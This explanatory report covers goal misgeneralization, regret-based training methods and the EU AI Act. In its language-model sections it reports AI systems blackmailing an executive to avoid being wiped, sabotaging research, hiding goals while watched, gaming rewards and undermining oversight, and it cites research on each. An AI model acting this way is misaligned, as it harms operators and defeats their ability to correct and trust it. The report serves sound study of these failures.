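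This argument assumes that the developer has enough data for the training score to reliably estimate the score on new situations of the same kind. This assumption is much less demanding than knowing which proxy goals the system might learn, and developers can check it with separate test data. For a system whose mistakes are all fairly minor, such as one that sorts customer emails, good average performance may be enough.

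But an average can hide serious harm. Over ten years, the ambulance service takes 400,000 calls, of which 40 are surge calls. If the dispatch system sends every patient to the nearest hospital, each of these 40 patients waits 103 minutes longer than necessary. Averaged over all 400,000 calls, the added delay is about 0.6 seconds per patient. No developer would reject a system for so small a delay. A representative test set of 20,000 calls would contain only two surge calls on average, and would probably contain none, since surge calls arrive together.

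The service could count long delays more heavily in the score, for example by treating a delay of more than an hour as a thousand times as bad as one of a few minutes. This would raise L in surge calls and make the proxy score worse in training, but only if the training data contain some surge calls.

The protection also ends when the mix of inputs changes during use. Langosco and colleagues observe that in many applications developers cannot collect data that match the conditions of use. People may also change the inputs deliberately. If a fraudster finds a rare type of transaction that a bank's system wrongly approves, the fraudster will make as many of those transactions as possible, and they will no longer be rare. The bank's training data could be a perfect sample of last year's transactions and still give little protection.

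In the ambulance example, no one needs to act in bad faith. Suppose the nearest hospital closes a third of its beds and becomes overwhelmed during one call in five instead of one in 10,000. The average delay rises from 0.6 seconds to more than 20 minutes, even though the dispatch system has not changed. The service could then retrain the system on newer records, in which surge calls would be common enough to affect what it learns. But by then, thousands of patients would already have waited too long at the wrong hospital.

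## Can training data be chosen to expose a wrong goal nobody has thought of?

If the ambulance service suspects that its system has learned "send to the nearest", it can simulate surge calls and add them until they make up 10% or 20% of the data. The service deliberately over-represents surge calls relative to the region's actual emergencies, because cases that separate the proxy goal from the intended one can have little effect on ordinary training when they are rare. This only works if the service already suspects the proxy goal. For proxies that nobody suspects, developers can use an algorithm that searches for situations where the current system does much worse than it could and trains the system on more of them.

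### Regret as a guide to what is missing

A system's regret in a situation is the gap between how well it does and how well it could do. In the winter surge, the dispatch system gets a patient treated in 128 minutes when 25 were possible, so its regret is 103 minutes. On an ordinary day it picks the best hospital and its regret is zero. Its regret is also zero for a call from a remote valley where treatment would take 90 minutes at either hospital, because no other choice would have improved this bad outcome.

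Abdel Sadek and colleagues write the regret of a policy π in a situation θ as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the average score under the intended goal and the maximum is over every possible policy π′. The regret on a mix of situations is the average over that mix.

Ordinary training uses a fixed mix of situations. The minimax regret objective instead evaluates each policy on the mix that gives it the highest average regret, and selects the policy for which this figure is lowest. Researchers describe this as a game between the policy and an adversary, an algorithm that picks the mix with the most regret for each policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the objective to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage.

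An adversary that looked for low scores instead would keep finding cases like the remote valley, where the system can learn nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with their maze games. In most training runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary mazes.

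### What the objective guarantees

Theorem 2 of the same paper guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within the training tolerance ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in use is within ε of the best possible average. This bound does not include the share of separating cases in the original data.

The mix of situations that the trained policy meets in use is one the adversary could have picked, so its regret in use cannot exceed its worst-case regret. A policy can observe which situation it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and so is its regret in use.

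In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.01, ordinary training could produce a system that falls more than 0.4 short in use. Under minimax regret, the adversary would choose only separating cases, where the same system's regret is more than 80 times the tolerance, at over 0.8, so training that reaches its target cannot produce that system.

Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best possible score on every mix solves the minimax regret objective with tolerance ε. If the adversary finds only mixes within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

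The guarantee can become nearly worthless when the system cannot observe what matters. Suppose the dispatch system receives no waiting times, so it can't tell a surge call from any other. Choosing the nearer hospital, A, delays a patient by 103 minutes in a surge, and choosing the other hospital, B, delays a patient by 12 minutes on an ordinary day. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret sends about 90% of patients to B at random, for an average regret of about 10.7 minutes in both conditions. If surges account for one call in 10,000, always choosing A would delay patients by less than a second on average. A system trained to minimize worst-case regret would therefore delay nearly everyone to guard against an event it can't detect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such cases, in which the guarantee loosens by the size of this worst-case regret. They consider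 this a limitation of standard minimax regret that a refined objective could address.

### Two algorithms that look for regret

No algorithm can examine every possible mix, so practical methods approximate the adversary with a store of difficult levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods, each with a store of 4,096 levels.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) has two kinds of round. In about two rounds out of three, the algorithm generates new levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent does not train in these rounds. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on stored levels, mostly those with the highest regret, and the algorithm updates its regret estimates.

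Suppose one generated level in a thousand is a separating case and the agent follows the proxy. After 100,000 new levels, the algorithm will have seen about 100 separating cases. If it keeps them all, they make up about 2.4% of the store, 24 times their original share, and the agent trains on them even more often than that share implies because their regret is high. Once the agent learns to handle them, their regret falls and other levels replace them.

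ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") adds a third step. After each replay round, it makes 12 small random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and stores the edited levels that have high regret. A single separating level can therefore produce many variants.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. To see how much a better estimate would help, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the exact best score, which they could do only because the games are simple. For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 orders in which the objects could be collected.

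### Results in three maze games

In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels to learn the intended goal. All the regret-based methods learned it with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination and was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust. Every practical method failed below some share of separating levels.

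The extra computing was one of the algorithm's smaller drawbacks. A training run in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the algorithm has to play additional levels to estimate regret.

When the ordinary training mix contained no separating levels, the outcome depended on which edits ACCEL could make. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls but not the cheese, so they never changed whether a level was separating. ACCEL therefore had no separating levels to amplify, and the agents learned the proxy. In a further experiment, one of the edits put the cheese in a random place or, in Keys and Chests, changed which object was scarce. ACCEL then filled its store with separating levels and prevented the failure, without anyone specifying the proxy. However, the researchers had supplied an edit that could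 change whether a level was separating.

Separating cases can also be enough when they are milder than the test cases. In another experiment on Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in the separating mazes was always within a square around the corner, while in the tests it could be anywhere. Ordinary training did badly for every size of square. The regret-based methods increased the share of separating mazes, and in some cases the agents learned to find the cheese wherever it was.

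The approach can backfire, as it did in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the separating levels, so an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, and its best score so far is a poor guide to what is possible. As an invented example, suppose the best possible score on a separating level is 2.5, the agent usually gets 1.0 and its record is 1.1. Its true regret is 1.5, but the estimate is 0.1. If it usually gets 2.4 on an ordinary level and its record is 2.7, the estimate is 0.3, so the algorithm selects the ordinary level. ACCEL's edits then produce more of the wrong levels. Researchers are still working on this weakness, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

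### Generating the missing situations outside a game

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal, but they assume that the system can train in cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal once the algorithm has found them. They suggest that simulators could supply these cases, and so could models that have learned to generate environments or predict how a scene will develop.

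Each call in the dispatch system is a row of numbers, so the service could generate new cases by randomly changing every field, including the driving times, the waits and the time of day. Some of the edited calls would combine a short drive with a two-hour wait, and a regret-based method would find them whether or not anyone suspected that the system had learned "send to the nearest". But if hospital A sometimes loses its only CT scanner for a day and the records have no field for equipment, no edit to the existing fields would produce that situation. The imaginary scheduling assistant from before the pandemic has the same problem unless its developers include infection risk among the things that can change.

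The search therefore spares developers from listing the possible wrong goals, but they still have to list what can vary. That is easier, because a service can write down the facts that affect an emergency without guessing which of them its system will ignore, though people still get it wrong. For the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres, Shah and colleagues report a sensible suggestion to train it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns whom to follow. The researchers who made this suggestion already knew about the failure.

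Photographs and medical scans are harder to edit than rows of numbers. Software can add a ruler to a picture of a skin lesion, but it can't easily show how the same lesion would look with a different disease. Doing that realistically would require much of the medical knowledge the system is supposed to learn.

### Getting the feedback right in unusual cases

The other assumption is that feedback in separating cases reliably favours the intended goal. In the maze games, the program awards a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Outside games, feedback is most reliable where an outcome is easier to check than to achieve. For example, a driving simulator can detect a collision even though nobody can write a complete set of rules for avoiding one.

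If adding the driving time to the waiting time always gives the right answer, the dispatch service can label any number of edited calls, but it could have programmed that rule instead of training a system. If the right answer also depends on the patient's injuries and on which surgeons are on duty, no formula can label an edited call, and there is no real patient whose outcome could be checked. The service would have to ask a reviewer, who may be least reliable in these cases.

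Wrong feedback also affects a regret-based method more than ordinary training, because the method looks for situations where the system scores badly, including those where the score is wrong. In the earlier example, a reviewer who forgot the closed bridge mislabeled 2,000 of the 3,000 night calls. A system that answers every call correctly would match only a third of the labels, so its apparent regret would be high. The algorithm would replay those calls until the system learned to repeat the reviewer's mistake. This risk follows from the method's design, but the maze experiments could not reveal it because their rewards were correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare cases.

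### Rebalancing and editing labeled examples

Researchers who train classifiers on labeled examples have studied a similar problem, which they call spurious correlation. Waterbirds, a standard test from around 2020, consists of photographs of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the separating cases, because recognising the bird and recognising the background give different answers for them.

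The usual remedy is to rebalance the four combinations by discarding common examples or giving rare ones more weight. Suppose 950 of 1,000 images have the expected background. A model that looks only at the background scores 95%. If the mismatched images count as much in total as the matched ones, the same model scores 50%, which is no better than guessing, so training pushes it strongly away from the shortcut.

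Rebalancing requires somebody to identify the shortcut and label it in every example, so it cannot be used against a proxy nobody has thought of. Even when the shortcut is known, the benefits can be modest, as they were in Tan and colleagues' tests on text. Rebalancing also adds no variety. Weighting the 50 mismatched images 19 times as heavily still leaves only 50 images, which a large network may memorise.

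Some methods avoid the labeling by training one model, then giving the examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second. This is close to the regret-based approach. A perfect score is possible on every labeled example, so a model's regret there equals its error. These methods don't require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance, but they can't find cases missing from the data, and they give extra weight to mislabeled examples as well as informative ones.

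Counterfactual editing creates the missing cases. An editor makes the smallest change to an existing example that alters the right answer, such as rewriting a few words to make a favourable film review unfavourable. In the ambulance records, the editor could copy an ordinary call, raise the wait at hospital A from 5 minutes to 120 and change the label from A to B. The two calls differ only in waiting time, so a system that ignores waiting times cannot get both right.

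This method is limited because editors change only the features they believe matter, so their edits give no information about the others. The editors may also introduce a new shortcut. If they usually make a review unfavourable by inserting "not", a model can learn to look for that word. ACCEL avoids this particular problem by editing at random and letting the game determine the right behaviour, but it again needs a reliable reward in every edited case.

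### Keeping more than one goal in play

There will still be situations that no data set can cover. Developers can still try to build systems that recognise when their training did not settle a question and then ask a person, as Shah and colleagues suggested. Researchers have run a small test of a related idea in CoinRun.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 new levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. An algorithm compared images from these levels with the training images and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward, one matching "reach the end" and the other "reach the coin". A person could look at one image for each hypothesis and choose between them with a single yes-or-no answer. The agent then practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using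 the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

Across 50,000 further levels, this agent reached the coin 71.70% of the time. The standard agent reached it 59.13% of the time, and a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right reached it 55.50% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses without asking a question reached it 65.42% of the time, so in this case asking one question raised the success rate by about six percentage points compared with hedging.

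These results are encouraging but hard to build on. The algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five researchers, including the lead author, worked for the company that developed it. The agent also needed images from the new conditions, so the method applies only after conditions have changed and someone has recorded the change. Asking a question helps only if the intended goal is among the hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues tested one game, in which one of the two hypotheses was correct.

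### Asking an expert for help

An agent could instead hand individual decisions to an expert when a situation seems unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the end of the level. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the expert. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask for help, running each experiment on 1,000 levels.

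Five of the rules used the agent's own uncertainty, for example asking for help whenever its most probable action had an unusually low probability. All five beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

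Trinh and colleagues then used software that detects unusual inputs. It barely improved on the uncertainty rules when applied to the raw images, but worked better when applied to the agent's internal representation of them. Neither version beat an agent that asked for the expert's help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat the uncertainty rules, probably because it brought in the expert before the agent had passed the coin.

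To find out what a good rule would look like, the researchers trained two more rules directly in the new levels, which a real developer could not do. The rule that received the raw images requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none without it. The rule that received only the original agent's internal representation requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent had no representation of the coin. In training, the coin gave the agent no information that the wall did not, so the narrow data that produced the wrong goal also kept the agent from representing what a warning would need.

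Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 23 methods and 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies for deciding when the agent or the expert should be in control. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Policies trained with access to the expert and the new conditions performed substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the existing methods have much room for improvement.

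Trinh and colleagues reported only how often the agent asked for help, but Danesh and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for each step under the expert's control. The penalty ranged from zero to the average reward that the expert earns per step. At the maximum penalty, an agent that hands over the entire task earns a total reward of about zero, which seems fair for an automated system whose operator makes all the decisions.

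Developers also have to decide, before an agent has met the new conditions, how readily it should ask for help. Danesh and colleagues simulated the problem with a half-trained agent as the novice and the fully trained one as the expert. Methods tuned this way were the best in 14 of the 19 environments. But the procedure requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions, and the researchers left out environments where they could not make the simulation realistic enough. All their experts were programs, which don't get tired or approve whatever the machine proposes, as people might.

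Random asking may not work as well for systems that make one-off decisions. A CoinRun level lasts for many steps, so an expert who takes over at several random moments can steer the agent back to the coin, but a dispatch decision is final once the ambulance has left. If the service refers a random tenth of its 40,000 calls a year to a person, dispatchers handle about 11 a day. In a surge of 40 calls, they correct about four, and the other 36 patients go to the overwhelmed hospital.

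A mathematical result suggests that well-timed questions could do much better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that starts with no knowledge in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Without help, the agent can find out whether a new action leads to lasting success or lasting disaster only by trying it. In the paper, the agent may ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The paper proves that an algorithm exists for which both the average regret per step, measured against the mentor's own performance, and the rate of questions approach zero over time, so the agent ends up nearly as good as the mentor and rarely needs to ask.

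The speed of this process depends on the number of dimensions, n, used to describe the situation. In the bound, total regret over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constant factors, after a million steps the average regret per step falls to about 3% of its initial level if n is 1, but only to about 53% if n is 10.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that what it learned in one applies to similar ones. This is the difficult part for goal misgeneralization, because a separating case can resemble the training data in almost every respect. A surge call has the same roads, symptoms and two hospitals as a thousand earlier calls, and differs in one number. If the similarity measure gives that number little weight, the agent treats the call as familiar and does not ask.

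## Does the very broad training of language models remove the problem?

The agents in the maze and platform games had trained only in those games. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has much broader training. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The AI Act does not require this text to be representative, but the text covers far more situations than any game or set of ambulance records. The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. They often add reinforcement learning, with rewards from human raters or automatic graders.

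### The case for breadth

Human writing contains many accounts of epidemics, heatwaves and ambulances queuing outside full hospitals. If someone asks a current language model where to send a patient when the nearest hospital has a two-hour wait and the next one has none, it will almost certainly give the right answer and explain why. If developers had built the imaginary scheduling assistant on such a model, it would have learned from accounts of earlier epidemics that people avoid restaurants when a disease is spreading, even if Alice's own records contained no example.

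Pretraining may also improve a system's inductive bias, because people often write about getting patients treated quickly and hardly ever about keeping the drive short for its own sake. Shah and colleagues list pretraining and larger training sets among techniques that often make systems more robust.

Some experiments support this view. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers in one narrow field at a time, such as car maintenance or personal finance. They then gave it 44 prompts on other subjects and used a second model to look for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. The fine-tuning did not make the model misbehave. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models from several developers on harmless answers to 12 sets of prompts and obtained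 almost the same result.

A maze agent trained on data that was just as narrow and correct often learned the wrong goal, so broad training seems to help. But these tests mainly checked for obvious faults such as malice, dangerous advice and deception, so a model that had learned to send every patient to the nearest hospital would have passed.

### Knowing the intended goal and pursuing it

A system can use the same knowledge for many goals. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary AI systems, both highly intelligent and well informed. The first does its task as the designers intended. The second has a different goal, but it understands the intended one perfectly and can predict that the designers will shut it down if it behaves badly, so it hides its own goal by behaving well while they are watching. The two systems act identically in training, so correct feedback would be the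 same for both.

In another story, Shah and colleagues describe a company that trains a coding assistant by having programmers review its proposed changes and click a "merge" button to accept them. The assistant learns the proxy goal of getting people to click the button. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. As the assistant learns more about the world, it finds other ways, and eventually steals money to bribe the programmers. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

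In this story, the two goals lead to different behavior only because the assistant has broad knowledge. An assistant that knew only about code could get clicks only by writing good code.

These arguments show that a model's ability to describe the intended goal is weak evidence that it pursues that goal, though they do not show that well-informed systems usually have bad goals. Better evidence about a model's goals comes from cases in which it had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it.

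### Two early cases

Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, on simple arithmetic. Without training it further, they gave it a prompt with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, so the computer always asked the user for both values before answering.

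The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but often asked an unnecessary question when there were none. For 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied, correctly answered 8.

This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The examples were correct and Gopher could do the sum, but every example fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher's pretraining had surely included many sums without unknowns, and the prompt even included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the pattern in the ten examples outweighed both. The researchers designed the test to produce this failure, which was harmless, and a current model would probably not make the same mistake.

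InstructGPT, the model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, is harder to classify. Before OpenAI fine-tuned it, the underlying model responded to the same question with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. The fine-tuning therefore taught it to answer informatively, but Shah and colleagues could not tell whether the raters had rewarded harmful answers. One of InstructGPT's developers told them privately that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, because some raters preferred them and others did not, which would mean that the feedback on harmful questions was right only some of the time.

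### When bad examples in one field affect everything else

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for the eradication of humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

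*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues also ran. In one they trained the model on secure code, and in the other on insecure code that users had requested for a benign educational purpose. Neither produced the effect, although the second also taught the model to write insecure code. The model's wider behaviour therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

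Wang and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in any one field made the model misbehave broadly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model that had learned to give bad advice on car maintenance responded to a request for ten quick ways to make money by first suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

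The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a different model, o3-mini, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that training can easily bring out broad misbehaviour, perhaps because the model already represents it.

That representation probably comes from broad pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate a model's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers. In the pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening the pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced misbehaviour.

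OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would do well at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's code is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class on security is not. A model pretrained on human writing has learned about both kinds of people, and the examples in the training task determine which kind it acts like.

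Wang and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of pretraining. The smallest versions often produced incoherent answers whatever the data. Among the larger ones, emergent misalignment generally increased with pretraining. In this experiment, more pretraining did not protect the model against bad examples, though more pretraining is not quite the same as broader pretraining.

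### Disagreement about the cause

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Before fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 (−1 would be perfect), compared with about −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

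Instructing a model to behave like an evil character did not produce this pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. One weakness of the study is that an AI model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with those of human judges.

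Li and colleagues' result suggests that bad examples do the most damage in situations that resemble them, but it does not explain why the resemblance extends as far as it does, from car repairs to bank robbery. Domingues and colleagues consider the reason for the broad spread an open question. They fine-tuned the eight models on 13 harmful data sets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding items from the same field as the fine-tuning data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often misbehaved in very different ways, though some of these differences may be due to chance because each model was fine-tuned only once on each data set.

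### Is emergent misalignment goal misgeneralization?

By Shah and colleagues' definition, emergent misalignment is mostly the result of faulty feedback, because the training data presented wrong or harmful answers as good ones. If someone wanted a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise pleasant, the feedback would match the intended goal, and the model's broad malice would be goal misgeneralization. The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and training produced the broader goal.

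Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is a more realistic source of faulty feedback. Domingues and colleagues list work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as a case in which reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use to build their products, led to emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues let a model exploit flawed rewards on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Differences in models, data and tests make these results hard to compare.

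This research strengthens the case for removing errors from training data, since errors that follow a pattern in one field can damage a model's behaviour in others. The size of the danger in ordinary data is less certain. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the share of incorrect answers. With natural data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

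The damage can also be easy to repair. OpenAI took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers had returned to 0%. Good examples in one field also improved behaviour in others, which is consistent with the case for breadth.

### Safety training that covered only conversation

The closest thing to goal misgeneralization in a commercial language model is behavior that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025. Models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions when researchers placed them in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

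In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models chose blackmail. They quote a typical example of a model's reasoning before it made that choice. The model wrote that using personal information this way could be considered blackmail, but that its assigned goal justified it. It could therefore describe what was wrong with the action, but took it anyway.

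The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other parts of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools such as email, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that acts on its own.

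Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on habits from pretraining where its safety training did not reach, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the underlying model. But the rate of misbehavior was still quite high under the name Claude.

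Their evidence against the other explanations is weaker. They argue that the rewards were probably not at fault because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only tasks designed to make the model less harmful, so it provides little evidence about whether the tasks that teach coding and other skills had encouraged ruthless behaviour.

### Which safety data worked

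Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. They added these data to Claude Sonnet 4's training and measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour for each data set and its size in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

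| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI declines the unethical option in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

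The scenarios in the second row are separating cases, because "achieve the assigned goal by any means" and "behave ethically" call for different actions in them. In the maze games, enough separating cases with correct feedback fixed the problem. Here, about 10,000 of them reduced misbehaviour by only a third, possibly because the responses often ignored the unethical option without giving a reason. A model with good values might respond this way, but so might one that didn't notice the option or didn't need it. A response that explains why the option is wrong makes these other explanations less likely.

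The data set that worked best was also the least like the test. In its examples, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The AI faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. Surface similarity between the training and test situations does not easily explain this result on its own.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of questions. Claude drafted each answer in the advice data, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The researchers also tried selecting responses with the preference model, the automatic scorer Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This worked worse than selecting responses that declined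 the unethical option, and the researchers suspect that the scorer did not reliably identify good behaviour in such settings. If Anthropic had broadened the safety training earlier using the same scorer, some of the new feedback might have been wrong.

Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated assessment of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains on known failures can therefore lose the ability to detect others.

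### Changing what the model falls back on

If models revert to habits from pretraining, developers could try to change those habits. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then trained models on them in the style of pretraining. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none dealt with blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

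Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. Models that could recall more of it also tended to resort to blackmail less often, so knowing the intended goal was partly linked to acting on it. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

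Broadening the safety training had a smaller effect than changing the kind of training. The researchers took existing conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, added descriptions of tools the model could use and varied the background instructions. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for handling it. Models trained on a mix that included these versions improved slightly but significantly faster on the three tests than models trained only on the simple conversations.

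The order of training also seems to matter, though the experiments did not isolate its effect. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept goals from an early stage. But OpenAI's 120 examples of secure code reversed an earlier stage of bad training almost at once. Both results would fit if later training controls behavior in situations it covers well and the effects of earlier training reappear elsewhere. Nobody has tested this directly in language models.

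The experiments do not settle whether Claude 4's blackmail was goal misgeneralization. The model clearly had the skill to behave well, since a small amount of additional training made it do so. If the feedback in its safety training was correct, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, the failure largely fits Shah and colleagues' definition. But the researchers did not establish which goal the model was pursuing. It might have been trying to preserve itself, achieve its assigned goal, or continue a story in the expected way. If it was continuing a story, the wrong behaviour came from pretraining and not from a proxy that the safety training had rewarded.

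### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence on safety data comes from one company, which ran its own tests on its own smaller and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests of harmful behaviour by agents, but they do not treat this as a guarantee of safety in other situations.

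In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that leading models from several developers, including recent Claude models, still acted against their operators' wishes or helped users do harm in other simulated settings, sometimes despite recognising the conflict. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results do not show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

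Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The second of Shah and colleagues' imaginary systems would need this ability, since it behaves well only while its developers are watching. Broad pretraining probably makes the ability easier to acquire, because the training data include a great deal of writing about AI and how people test it.

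## Does Article 10 require, allow or discourage data that separate the goals?

Training on enough cases that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, with correct feedback, fixed the maze agents, and a well-chosen set of examples greatly reduced misbehaviour in a language model. Article 10 of the EU AI Act mentions neither goals nor such cases. On the most plausible interpretation, it allows providers to add these cases and probably requires them to cover those they can foresee within the system's intended purpose. It does not require providers to look for wrong goals that nobody suspects, and some of the surrounding rules could discourage them from looking.

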